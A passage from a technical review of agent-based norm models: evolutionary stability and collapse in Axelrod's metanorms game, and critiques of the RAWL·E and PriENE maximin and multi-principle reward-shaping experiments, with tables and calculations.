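To explain the late collapse, Galán and Izquierdo looked for evolutionarily stable states. A state lists every agent's boldness and vengefulness. It is evolutionarily stable if all agents expect the same score and if any single agent that changed its strategy would expect a strictly lower score than each of the others, who would still expect equal scores. Selection then has no difference in expected scores to act on until a mutant appears, and it tends to remove the mutant.

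The norms game has only one such state, total collapse, in which everyone has boldness 1 and vengefulness 0. The metanorms game has two. One is the same collapse, and in the other everyone has vengefulness 1 and boldness 4/169, or about 0.024. These results assume that the traits are continuous instead of limited to eight values.

A short calculation shows where 4/169 comes from. Suppose everyone is fully vengeful. In a given round, an agent with boldness b defects with probability b, and the probability that it defects and a particular other agent sees it is b²/2. Defecting puts it 4 points ahead of each other agent, because it gains 3 and the other loses 1. Being punished by all 19 costs it 171 points, but each punisher loses 2. Its expected lead from its own boldness is therefore

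$$A(b)=4b-169\cdot\frac{b^2}{2}$$

which is largest at b = 4/169. An agent out to maximize its own score, regardless of everyone else's, would choose the slightly lower 3/171. Selection in this model rewards doing better than others, so harming them counts as an advantage.

Stability in this sense protects a society against only one mutant at a time, and only on average. Several changes in a row can still move the society from the good state to the bad one.

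### How the norm decays when nobody breaks it

The weak point of metanorms is that agents defect only when they are unlikely to be seen. In a fully vengeful society, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it saves 2 points. Each of 18 others may notice with probability S and take 9 points from it, so its expected penalty is 162S. Punishing is better only if S is above 1 in 81. Once boldness falls below that level, agents that ignore the remaining defections are almost never caught, and they outscore vengeful agents. If average vengefulness halves, the threshold doubles to 2 in 81. As forgiveness spreads, it therefore becomes the better choice over a wider range of S, and eventually boldness does better too.

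The population can also leave this state by chance. In the computer model, boldness moves in steps of 1/7, so the value nearest to 4/169 is 0, and an agent with a boldness of 0 never defects. When no one defects, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, so selection cannot maintain it. It drifts up and down as agents happen to leave more or fewer copies. If it has drifted low by the time a bold mutant appears, the mutant goes unpunished and multiplies.

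### Payoffs, mutation and selection

Galán and Izquierdo then changed Axelrod's settings one at a time, with 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations for each variant.

Cutting the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% made the norm collapse sooner and stay collapsed longer. At the original rate, more than one mutation occurs per generation, so bold mutants keep appearing and regularly give vengeful agents a chance to penalize forgiving ones. At the lower rate, a mutation occurs about once every eight generations, so vengefulness has more time to drift between mutations.

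They also divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, so that an agent loses 0.2 points for punishing a bystander and 0.9 for being punished as one. The norm then collapsed quickly. By the calculation above, punishing a defector would now benefit an agent only if S were above about 0.12, but agents with a boldness near 0.024 never defect when S is that high, so the good state is no longer stable.

Galán and Izquierdo defend the smaller payoffs as more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who failed to complain about it. They add that Axelrod's payoffs are extreme. In one round an agent can gain 3 points by defecting, but it can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Mahmoud and colleagues reply that the result is unsurprising, because an agent that may lose more by punishing than by abstaining has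 little reason to punish. That is a fair point about the size of the cut, but it also implies that the metanorm works only if penalties for bystanders are heavy, which is a substantial condition for a general remedy.

A third set of changes concerned selection. Axelrod's rule is only one way to let successful strategies spread, so Galán and Izquierdo tried three more:

- A random tournament draws two agents and copies the one with the higher score, 20 times over.
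- A roulette wheel copies agents with a probability proportional to their lead over the lowest scorer.
- Average selection copies every agent at or above the mean twice and drops the rest.

All three alternative rules allow chance to change the population more in one generation than Axelrod's rule does, and the results varied considerably with the choice of rule. Under the random tournament, the norm soon collapsed, and the long-run probability of finding it collapsed was close to 1.

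Surprisingly, a stronger temptation to defect helped the norm, which held in almost all runs when the temptation rose from 3 points to 10. A smaller penalty for defecting had much the same effect. With a temptation of 10, boldness in the good state rises to 11/169, or about 1 in 15, so defections are seen often enough for bystanders who don't punish them to get caught. The same logic applies when traits vary in steps of 1/7. Among fully vengeful agents that never defect, a mutant with boldness 1/7 falls behind by about 1.15 points a round when the temptation is 3, but by only 0.15 when it is 10, so mild offenders last longer and their defections keep giving agents reason to enforce the norm.

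Galán and Izquierdo think this depends on a single trait governing both kinds of punishment. Otherwise, they argue, agents could gain an advantage by following the norm but avoiding the losses from enforcing it. Axelrod had made a similar guess. Prietula and Conway tested it by letting the two kinds of vengefulness evolve separately. They found that the norm still emerged and that punishment was more efficient than before. The argument is plausible, but the experimental evidence so far is against it.

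### Tied scores

The dispute over how often the norm collapses is largely about how Axelrod's rule for copying agents applies when all scores are equal, a detail with no social meaning. In a generation without defections, all agents score 0 and the standard deviation is 0, so every agent is exactly one standard deviation above the mean. Taken literally, Axelrod's rule then gives each agent two copies. Galán and Izquierdo applied the rule this way and removed half of the 40 copies at random, noting that another choice could significantly alter the long-run results.

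Mahmoud and colleagues instead gave each agent a single copy in this one case. They argued that doubling everyone defeats the purpose of favouring high scorers. Collapse fell from nearly 70% of runs to 128 in 1,000. In one of their examples, random removal cut average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation, although no agent had done anything. With single copies, a generation without defections passes on its strategies unchanged except for mutations, which prevents most of the drift that could lead to collapse.

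Their version also does not fit the simple explanation about mutation. The later paper *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) extends the test to more runs. The table shows the share of runs that had collapsed after a million generations.

| Mutation rate | Runs | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 13% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 80% |
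| 0.1% | 1,000 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0% |

The peak is based on ten runs and could easily be off by 20 points or more, but the rise and fall around it is clear. Lowering the mutation rate hurts the norm at first and then protects it. The protection at the lowest rate may well depend on the single-copy rule, since under that rule vengefulness hardly changes without mutation.

The 13% figure is also not necessarily final. If runs kept collapsing at the same rate and never recovered, half would have collapsed after about five million generations.

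### Who has to see the offence

In Axelrod's model, an agent can punish a bystander for ignoring a defection that the punisher did not see. Mahmoud and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for systems such as file-sharing networks, and tested what happens without it. They first replaced selection with imitation, in which poorly performing agents copy the strategy of a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score. The norm then held in every run of a million steps. When they also required the punisher to have seen the defection, the norm collapsed in every run. Under this requirement, a bystander can be punished only if the same third party sees both the defection and the failure to punish it, which is rare when defections are well hidden.

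Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, reached a related result by letting agents observe and punish only their neighbours. They placed 50 agents on about 6,000 different networks. They counted the norm as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7, and as collapsed when average boldness was at least 6/7 and average vengefulness at most 1/7. The norm was collapsed 95% of the time on one network and established 95% of the time on another.

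Much of the difference came from the number of triangles, groups of three agents who are all linked to one another, because only an agent linked to both the defector and the bystander can enforce the metanorm. The norm did better with more triangles and worse when agents had more links without more triangles.

### Whether a million generations matter

Galán and Izquierdo raise an objection to their own method. Real societies change constantly, so the long-run behaviour of a model with fixed rules may be irrelevant to them. If a metanorm held for 300,000 generations, for example, the circumstances it was meant for might all have changed by then.

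They answer that nothing in the model fixes how long a generation is. If agents revise their strategies once a week, 300,000 generations take nearly 6,000 years, but if software agents revise once a second, they take three and a half days. They also argue that short runs can show only that collapse is delayed, while Axelrod's claim was that it is prevented. Finally, they add that a modeller cannot know whether the long run matters before looking at it.

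The first two answers are convincing, but they allow a modest version of Axelrod's result, in which the metanorm gives a society a long period of cooperation that it would not otherwise have had. The variants with weaker penalties for bystanders or selection by random tournament are a more serious threat to that version. The norm collapses quickly in them, so the objection about the distant future does not apply.

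## RAWL·E: agents that reward themselves for helping the worst-off

In Axelrod's metanorms game, agents enforce the norm by fining each other, and the norm can decay because punishers lose points when they fine others. The RAWL·E agents of Woodgate and colleagues avoid this loss by sanctioning only themselves. They give themselves a bonus for improving the position of the worst-off agent and a penalty for making it worse. Their name refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed maximin as a principle of fairness in 1958.

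RAWL·E societies beat baseline societies on every average the paper reports. The gains are large for the worst-off agent's well-being, which the bonus targets directly, and much smaller for food and survival. Some of the gain may come from a change in the agents' other rewards, which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of the principle.

RAWL·E uses a philosophical principle because how agents behave can differ from how they ought to behave. An agent that learns norms by copying its neighbours will also copy exploitation if it is common. Woodgate and colleagues argue that a principle such as maximin gives agents a standard that does not depend on how others behave. That seems right, although the designers still have to choose the standard, and here they chose maximin over its rivals.

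### Tall agents, short agents and unequal gardens

Four agents share a grid with 12 berries. Each starts with a health of 5.0, loses 0.01 per step and gains 0.1 for each berry it eats, and it dies if its health reaches 0. Agents act one at a time, in a new random order each step. On its turn, an agent moves one cell, eats a berry from its bag or, if its health is at least 0.6, throws a berry from its bag to another agent. It also picks up a berry in its cell if there is one it can harvest. An episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if all four agents die.

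The two worlds make access to food unequal in different ways. In the capabilities harvest, on an 8 by 4 grid, only tall agents can harvest berries in trees, and only short agents can harvest berries on the ground. In the allotment harvest, on a 16 by 4 grid, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. In both worlds, agents with plenty of berries can feed those without by throwing berries across the grid.

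A new berry grows only when an agent eats one, so a berry kept in a well-fed agent's bag delays the growth of the next. Food that agents kept snatching from each other similarly delayed new food in Hales's version of the finder-keeper model. Throwing the berry to an agent that will eat it sooner could increase the total harvest as well as help the recipient.

The experimenters measure an agent's well-being as the number of steps it could survive without finding more food:

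$$\text{well-being}=\frac{\text{health}+0.1\times\text{berries in bag}}{0.01}$$

Eating does not change this number, because it only moves 0.1 from the bag to the agent's health. Well-being falls by 1 on every step and rises by 10 when an agent picks up or catches a berry. A throw takes 10 from one agent and gives 10 to another, so total well-being does not change at that moment.

### The sanction, the learner and the record of norms

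The part of the agent that applies maximin is its ethics module. It compares the lowest well-being in the society before the agent's action, m, with the lowest well-being afterwards, m′, and returns a self-directed sanction F:

$$F=\begin{cases}+0.4 & \text{if } m'>m\\ \;\;\;0 & \text{if } m'=m\\ -0.4 & \text{if } m'<m\end{cases}$$

The agent adds F to the reward r from its environment and learns from the sum. F does not depend on how much the minimum changes, so raising it by 1 earns the same bonus as raising it by 10. The worst-off agent can also get the bonus by finding a berry for itself, since this usually raises the minimum. A higher minimum is therefore not by itself evidence that agents help each other.

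Unlike Jiang and Lu's maximin learners, which mostly left their resource idle, RAWL·E agents keep their ordinary rewards for finding and eating food, and the sanction directly follows an agent's own action. Both differences probably make the principle easier to learn from.

Each agent learns with a deep Q-network. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the return an agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. A neural network calculates these estimates from what the agent observes: its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate or, with a set probability, a random one. It stores its experiences, repeatedly draws 64 of them at random, and for each one moves its estimate toward the target

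$$y=r+F+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{-}(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. The agent updates that copy only every 50 steps, so the target does not shift with every correction.

Baseline agents learn in the same way, but without F. They also observe everyone's well-being, so RAWL·E agents have no advantage in knowing who is in need. Baseline agents earn 0.5 for throwing a berry to anyone, so they already have a reason to share, which makes them a more demanding comparison than purely selfish agents would be.

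A norms module records what the agents do as if-then rules. One rule that emerged tells an agent to throw when its health is high, it has a medium number of berries and its neighbour's well-being is low. The module gives each behaviour a fitness

$$\tau=\text{num}\times r'\times\lambda^{\eta}$$

where num is the number of times the agent has used the behaviour, r′ is the reward including the sanction, η is the behaviour's age and λ is a decay rate. With a λ of 0.9, for example, a behaviour that is five steps old, with 10 uses and a reward of 0.9, has a fitness of 5.3. Every ten steps, the module discards the least fit behaviours if the record has outgrown its limit.

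A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. In a society of four, all the agents must adopt it, because three is only 75%.

In the published algorithms, the Q-network chooses actions and the norms module summarizes those choices, but the recorded norms don't feed back into the choice of action. It would therefore be more accurate to attribute the better outcomes in RAWL·E societies to the sanction, which changes what agents learn to do, than to the norms that emerge, as Woodgate and colleagues do.

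### Well-being, the quantity behind the sanction

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes of each society. The tables below give means, with standard deviations in brackets. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. In the paper, values below 0.2 count as negligible, below 0.5 as small, below 0.8 as medium and anything higher as large.

| Well-being | World | Baseline | RAWL·E | Cohen's d |
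|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Capabilities | 5.81 (0.36) | 7.69 (0.62) | 3.71 |
| Minimum | Allotment | 7.18 (0.23) | 10.82 (1.65) | 3.09 |
| Gini index | Capabilities | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.02) | 1.58 |
| Gini index | Allotment | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.10 (0.04) | 1.58 |
| Total | Capabilities | 35.25 (3.62) | 37.05 (4.39) | 0.45 |
| Total | Allotment | 51.50 (9.90) | 59.80 (15.41) | 0.64 |

The minimum rose by 32% in the capabilities world and by 51% in the allotment world. Agents earn a bonus for raising this minimum, so the result mainly confirms that they learned from the sanction as intended. That was worth checking, given how Jiang and Lu's learners fared. The lower Gini index partly reflects the same change, since raising the lowest agent toward the others reduces inequality.

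If the averages for total and minimum well-being cover the same steps, the worst-off agent gained in both worlds with practically no loss to the other three as a group. In the allotment world, total well-being rose by 8.30 and the minimum by 3.64, so the other three together gained 4.66. In the capabilities world, the total rose by 1.80 and the minimum by 1.88, so the other three together lost 0.08.

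The paper's text gives the baseline's total well-being in the allotment world as 20.60 instead of 51.50. This must be a mistake, because 20.60 is the RAWL·E society's figure for berries eaten, and the published effect size of 0.64 follows from 51.50.

### Berries eaten and time survived

The sanction does not depend directly on how many berries agents eat or how long the society lasts, so these measures test whether the benefit extends beyond the quantity the agents trained on.

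| Measure | World | Baseline | RAWL·E | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | Capabilities | 3.62 (2.41) | 3.98 (2.52) | 0.15 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | Allotment | 3.79 (2.43) | 4.50 (2.73) | 0.27 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | Capabilities | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.63 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | Allotment | 0.14 (0.08) | 0.06 (0.03) | 1.32 |
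| Total berries eaten | Capabilities | 16.52 (10.41) | 16.96 (10.43) | 0.04 |
| Total berries eaten | Allotment | 18.94 (11.35) | 20.60 (12.28) | 0.14 |
| Survival time in steps | Capabilities | 38.07 (14.15) | 40.50 (13.48) | 0.18 |
| Survival time in steps | Allotment | 47.36 (7.67) | 48.19 (6.94) | 0.11 |

The more equal distribution of berries is the best evidence of a wider effect. The difference is statistically significant in both worlds (at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01) and large in the allotment world. The differences in total berries and in the fewest berries eaten are not significant in either world. Yet in their summary, Woodgate and colleagues cite higher berry consumption as the sign that social welfare improved. Total well-being would have supported that claim better, because it differs significantly in the allotment world.

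RAWL·E societies also survived longer, a statistically significant but negligible difference. The allotment world leaves little room for improvement, because the baseline already averages 47.36 of a possible 50 steps. Survival time is also a poor measure of how the worst-off fare. An episode continues until the last agent dies, so a society that loses three members early and keeps one alive to the end scores the full 50. A count of deaths would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

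The final results show no sign that RAWL·E agents learned less well than baseline agents. They ate at least as many berries, although each berry earned them less reward. Without learning curves, it is impossible to tell whether they needed more training to do this.

### How much more the agents threw

The norms module counted how often agents used cooperative norms, which prescribe throwing a berry. The average count rose from 14.61 to 26.58 in the capabilities world and from 26.32 to 41.94 in the allotment world. The average fitness of these norms also rose, from 25.61 to 57.62 and from 46.50 to 64.34 respectively. The counts are the fairer comparison because fitness includes the reward, and a RAWL·E agent's reward for a helpful throw includes the bonus.

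Woodgate and colleagues report effect sizes of about 0.25 for both counts, which would make the change in behaviour small. Those values do not match the published means and standard deviations. Applying the paper's own formula to those statistics gives medium effects of about 0.64 in the capabilities world and 0.54 in the allotment world. The increase in throwing therefore looks larger than they reported.

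The cooperative norms in RAWL·E societies were also more general. Under one norm from the capabilities world, agents throw a berry whenever their health is high. Woodgate and colleagues consider this a strength because the norm covers more situations. But the norm doesn't depend on whether the recipient needs the berry, so generality is a doubtful measure of how well agents apply maximin.

### What the standard deviations seem to measure

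According to the captions, the minimum and total values are combined across all episodes at each of the 50 steps. If the standard deviations come from those 50 combined values, they measure how the average episode changes over time and leave out most of the variation between episodes. The effect size above 3 therefore probably does not show that nearly every RAWL·E episode had a higher minimum than nearly every baseline episode, even though an effect that large normally would.

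The berry counts fit this explanation well. Suppose the number of berries eaten climbs steadily from 0 to a final value B. Over the steps of the episode, the running count then has

$$\text{mean}=\frac{B}{2},\qquad \sigma\approx\frac{B}{\sqrt{12}},\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\text{mean}}\approx0.58$$

The eight ratios in the published results for total and fewest berries all lie between 0.60 and 0.67. It would also explain why a difference of 0.11 standard deviations in survival, which has a separate value for every episode, is significant while a difference of 0.27 in the fewest berries is not.

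On this reading, agents ate roughly twice as many berries per episode as the table appears to show, about 38 in the baseline allotment society and 41 in the RAWL·E society. Every difference keeps the same direction, but the effect sizes for well-being and berries do not measure how reliably one society does better than the other from episode to episode, and they are not comparable with those for survival.

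### Cheaper generosity

The experimenters did not simply add the sanction to the baseline's rewards. They also changed several of those rewards for RAWL·E agents:

| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Foraging where a berry is | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trying to eat without berries | −0.2 | −0.1 |
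| Trying to throw without berries, enough health or a recipient | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Dying | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raising the minimum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Penalty from the ethics module | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate and colleagues made these changes so that the bonus would not give RAWL·E agents more reward overall, which they thought would make the results obvious. But the outcome measures count health, berries and steps, not reward, so a larger total reward would not have automatically improved the RAWL·E society's score. A learner's choices depend on how its options compare with each other, and the adjustment changes that comparison. It makes eating and foraging less attractive but leaves the reward for throwing unchanged. It also halves the penalty for a failed throw, so an agent loses less while it is learning when a throw will work.

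In this example, an agent has one berry and a worst-off neighbour. Throwing the berry would raise the minimum, while eating it would leave the minimum unchanged. The baseline agent gets an immediate reward of 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, so it gives up 0.5 by throwing. With the RAWL·E rewards but no sanction, it would give up only 0.3. The next table adds the sanction as the equation defines it.

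| Rewards | Eat | Throw | Advantage of throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| RAWL·E rewards without the sanction | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Baseline rewards with the sanction | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| RAWL·E rewards with the sanction | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

Of the 0.6 shift toward throwing, 0.4 comes from the sanction and 0.2 from the reduced value of eating. Neither change alone makes throwing the better choice in this situation. Agents maximize their return over the whole episode, so the immediate rewards do not settle what they will learn. For instance, when an agent eats a berry, another grows, and the agent may later find it. Still, the calculation makes it quite possible that a good part of the extra sharing comes from the reduced value of eating.

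The experiment included only the first and last rows of the table. A society with RAWL·E rewards but no sanction would isolate the effect of the change in rewards, and one with baseline rewards and the sanction would isolate the effect of the principle. Without these two societies, the results support the combined changes, but we can't tell how much of the effect is due to maximin.

### Potential-based shaping

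The sanction also changes the task itself. Ng, Harada and Russell set out when an added reward does this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They consider a potential Φ, which is any numerical score of a state, and the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from state s to state s′. This is the kind of shaping that Garrido-Merchán describes as leaving the problem intact. When an agent adds up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discount, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and last:

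$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts the value of every policy equally and doesn't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes which policies are best in at least one environment. In one of their examples, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress toward a goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

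The RAWL·E sanction does not have this form, because it depends only on the direction of a change. If the minimum goes from 10 to 8, then to 9 and back to 10, the sanctions are −0.4, +0.4 and +0.4. The agent gains 0.4 overall, although the worst-off agent is no better off than at the start. A potential equal to the minimum, without discounting, would give −2, +1 and +1, which add up to 0. The RAWL·E rule therefore rewards a steep drop followed by a gradual recovery, and an agent could in principle repeat this cycle to gain 0.4 each time.

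In the berry worlds, the bias may well run mostly the other way, because the minimum tends to fall slowly and recover in jumps. With the listed values, one berry offsets ten steps of decline. If a module compared the minimum once per step, and the minimum fell by 1 on each of nine steps and rose by 9 on the tenth, each agent would earn −3.2, again for no net change. Whether trained agents learned to exploit either pattern is unknown.

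An ethical sanction can change which behaviour is best only if it is not potential-based. A potential-based version of maximin might help agents learn faster, but once fully trained they would have no more reason to share than the baseline agents. The weakness of RAWL·E's sanction is that it ignores how much the minimum changes. A reward on every step in proportion to the current minimum would also change the best policy, and any dip in the minimum would lower an agent's total reward, however gradual the recovery.

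### Two versions of the penalty

The equation penalizes an agent when the minimum falls. But when describing the experiment, Woodgate and colleagues say an agent receives −0.4 if it could have improved the minimum and chose another action, and 0 if no such action was available.

The equation and the text state different moral rules. The equation forbids making the worst-off agent's position worse, but an agent that ignores someone in need gets 0 as long as the minimum well-being doesn't change. The rule in the text requires agents to help, so it penalizes that agent, but it excuses a fall in the minimum if no available action could have raised it. To apply this rule, the ethics module would have to work out what every other available action would have done, but the published algorithm receives only the well-being values before and after the action taken.

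The difference affects how much the altered reward table matters. Under the duty to help, an agent that eats its berry next to a worst-off neighbour also receives the penalty. Eating is then worth 0.4 and throwing 0.9 with RAWL·E rewards. With baseline rewards, eating would be worth 0.6 and throwing 0.9, so the sanction alone would make throwing the better immediate choice. The sanction alone would not do this under the equation, as calculated above. The case for crediting maximin is therefore stronger if the program follows the text.

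Both versions still reward a dip and recovery. Under the duty to help, going from 10 to 8 and back earns a net 0.4 if the agent could have prevented the drop by raising the minimum, and 0.8 if it could not.

### Health values that do not fit, and an unknown number of training runs

The listed settings cannot produce the published results. An agent with a health of 5.0 and a decay of 0.01 starts with a well-being of 500 and still has 450 after 50 steps without food. The reported minimum is between about 6 and 11, and the reported total for all four agents is at most 60. Some undocumented rescaling might account for the difference, but it would not explain why agents die. An agent loses only 0.5 of its 5.0 health over 50 steps, so none should die, yet the average episode in the capabilities world ended around step 38 in the baseline society. Health would also never fall below the 0.6 required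 for throwing.

Other settings the experimenters tried do not solve the problem. Even with the harshest combination on their list, a starting health of 5.0 and a decay of 0.1, an unfed agent would survive for 50 steps. The program must have used different values or included a loss of health the paper does not mention. If both societies ran under the same rules, the comparison may still be sound, but nobody could reproduce the numbers from the paper's description alone.

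The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs. The 2,000 episodes are repeated tests, and they could all come from a single trained society of each kind. In that case, they would show accurately how those two societies behave, but not whether training again would produce the same ranking. Patterson and colleagues' warning about describing a species from one rat would then apply. The paper states that the results were consistent across all the settings tried, but it gives no figures for the alternatives.

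It remains unclear which penalty the agents received, what health values they had and how many times the experimenters trained them. It should be possible to establish all three from the code, which Woodgate and colleagues have made public.

### Limits the experimenters state

Woodgate and colleagues say the main threat to validity is the simplicity of their worlds, which limits how far the results apply to the real world. They say they aimed to show how a philosophical principle can work inside a learning agent, and they propose testing more complex settings and other learning algorithms. The benefit was smaller in the capabilities world, and they suggest this was because agents got in each other's way on the smaller grid. That is plausible, but the two worlds also differ in who can reach which food, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

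A second limit is that RAWL·E adds the sanction to the reward for food, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. In this experiment, the bonus for raising the minimum is half the reward for eating a meal. An agent can therefore act against the principle whenever it gains enough by doing so. Woodgate and colleagues suggest combining rewards for good conduct with explicit prevention of unethical outcomes.

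The experiment also does not test mixed populations. Every agent in a RAWL·E society has the ethics module, so all of them have the same reason to share. In the finder-keeper model, norm-followers did well among themselves but badly among cheaters. RAWL·E agents might likewise do worse than baseline agents in a mixed society if the baseline agents accept berries and throw fewer back.

Maximin may produce unintuitive recommendations, fail to favour one action over another, or conflict with other principles. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) responds to these problems by giving agents several principles at once.

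## Which ethical principle, and in what company: PriENE and moral learners

RAWL·E agents follow one principle, so the experiment can't show whether another would have served the society better. Woodgate and Ajmeri trained societies on three principles separately and on a combination of all three, which they call PriENE. Compared with egoists, utilitarian agents on average produced a richer but more unequal society, and egalitarian agents produced a more equal but poorer one.

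### Three sanctions and their average

In the PriENE world, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can throw berries to each other, as in RAWL·E's worlds. An episode ends after 200 steps, or earlier if all the agents die. The baseline agents are egoists that learn from their own rewards with a deep Q-network. The ethical agents learn the same way but add a self-directed sanction.

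Let uᵢ be the well-being of agent i, n the number of living agents and μ their mean well-being. Each principle has its own score for the society:

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i \qquad M=\min_i u_i \qquad E=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|u_i-\mu|$$

As in RAWL·E's equation, the sanction is positive if the agent's action improved the score, negative if the action worsened it and zero otherwise. Utilitarian agents use U and maximin agents use M. Egalitarian agents use E, the total distance from perfect equality, which improves when it falls. A PriENE agent calculates all three sanctions and adds their average to the reward r from the environment:

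$$F=\frac{f_{\text{utilitarian}}+f_{\text{maximin}}+f_{\text{egalitarian}}}{3} \qquad r'=r+F$$

Averaging allows two principles to override a third. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention stricter alternatives, such as a negative sanction whenever any one principle is violated, but do not report testing them.

The same act can receive different sanctions under different principles. Suppose, for example, that four agents have a well-being of 2, 10, 10 and 18, and a berry is worth 1 to whoever holds it. Sanctions are +1, 0 or −1, and the example leaves out the health agents lose over time.

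| Event | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest agent throws a berry to the poorest | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
| The richest agent finds a berry | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The poorest agent finds a berry | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The utilitarian agent gets a bonus for every berry it finds for itself but none for sharing, because a throw leaves the total unchanged. In a world like this, the utilitarian sanction mostly makes foraging more rewarding, so a utilitarian agent may behave much like an egoist with a stronger incentive to forage.

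The egalitarian sanction penalizes a well-off agent for finding food. If k of the n agents are above the mean and one of them gains an amount δ, E rises by 2δ(1 − k/n), provided no agent crosses the mean. Agents with access to plentiful berry colours therefore have a reason to gather less, even when no other agent could have collected those berries.

### What each principle did to the society

Woodgate and Ajmeri ran 1,000 episodes and reported these means. The first three columns show how many berries agents accumulated, and the Gini index measures how unequal those counts were.

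| Society | Social welfare | Minimum | Maximum | Gini index | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist (baseline) | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

Whether the egalitarian and utilitarian societies improved on the baseline depends on the measure. The egalitarian society did the most for its worst-off member, raising the minimum by 57% over the baseline, but its total was 5% lower. The utilitarian society gathered 12% more than the baseline but was the most unequal of the five.

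The next table uses these figures to show who gained, dividing each society's difference from the baseline among the best-off agent, the worst-off agent and everyone in between.

| Society | Worst-off | In between | Best-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −0.10 | +0.70 | +7.42 | +8.02 |
| Maximin | +0.03 | +7.89 | +2.47 | +10.39 |
| Egalitarian | +1.17 | +1.73 | −6.20 | −3.30 |
| PriENE | +0.75 | +9.25 | −0.48 | +9.52 |

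More than 90% of the utilitarian gain went to the best-off agent, which fits the suspicion that the sanction mainly encourages agents to forage for themselves. More surprisingly, the maximin society became the richest of the five, but its worst-off member gained only 0.03 berries, and most of the increase went to agents in the middle.

No single principle came first on the measure closest to its own aim. Utilitarian agents ranked third on total welfare, maximin agents ranked third on the minimum, and egalitarian agents ranked second on the Gini index, missing first by 0.01. The sanctions depend on well-being while the measures count berries, so these rankings aren't quite a failure to learn the principles. Survival also matters, because utilitarian agents gathered fastest but maximin societies lasted longer. Dividing the average total by the average survival time gives 0.77 berries per step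 in the utilitarian society, 0.75 in the maximin society and 0.73 in the baseline.

Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasize that PriENE beat utilitarianism on total welfare, maximin on the minimum and egalitarianism on inequality. Those comparisons are correct, but they don't show that the egalitarian society had a higher minimum than PriENE and the maximin society had a higher total. PriENE looks like a good compromise because it came first or second on every measure except the maximum, and it's debatable whether a higher maximum is better.

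They call these results preliminary, and the table has no measure of variation. If the minimum varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two means over 1,000 episodes would have a standard error of about 0.09. The egalitarian gain of 1.17 would then be far too large to be due to chance, while maximin's 0.03 could easily be. This calculation covers only variation between episodes, and as with RAWL·E, the number of training runs is unknown, so even the larger differences might change if the agents were trained again. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the ethical agents' other rewards differed from the baseline's, as they did in RAWL·E.

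Each of the five societies contains only one kind of agent. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave mixed societies, whose members follow different principles, to future work, but other researchers had already begun testing agents with different principles against each other.

### Moral rewards in three dilemmas

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) paired agents with different moral rewards in three repeated games. The table shows what a player receives in one round.

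| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only this player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, players have reason to defect out of both greed and fear. In the volunteer's dilemma, only greed is a reason to defect, because the worst outcome for a player is that nobody volunteers. In the stag hunt, only fear is a reason to defect, because a player that expects its partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

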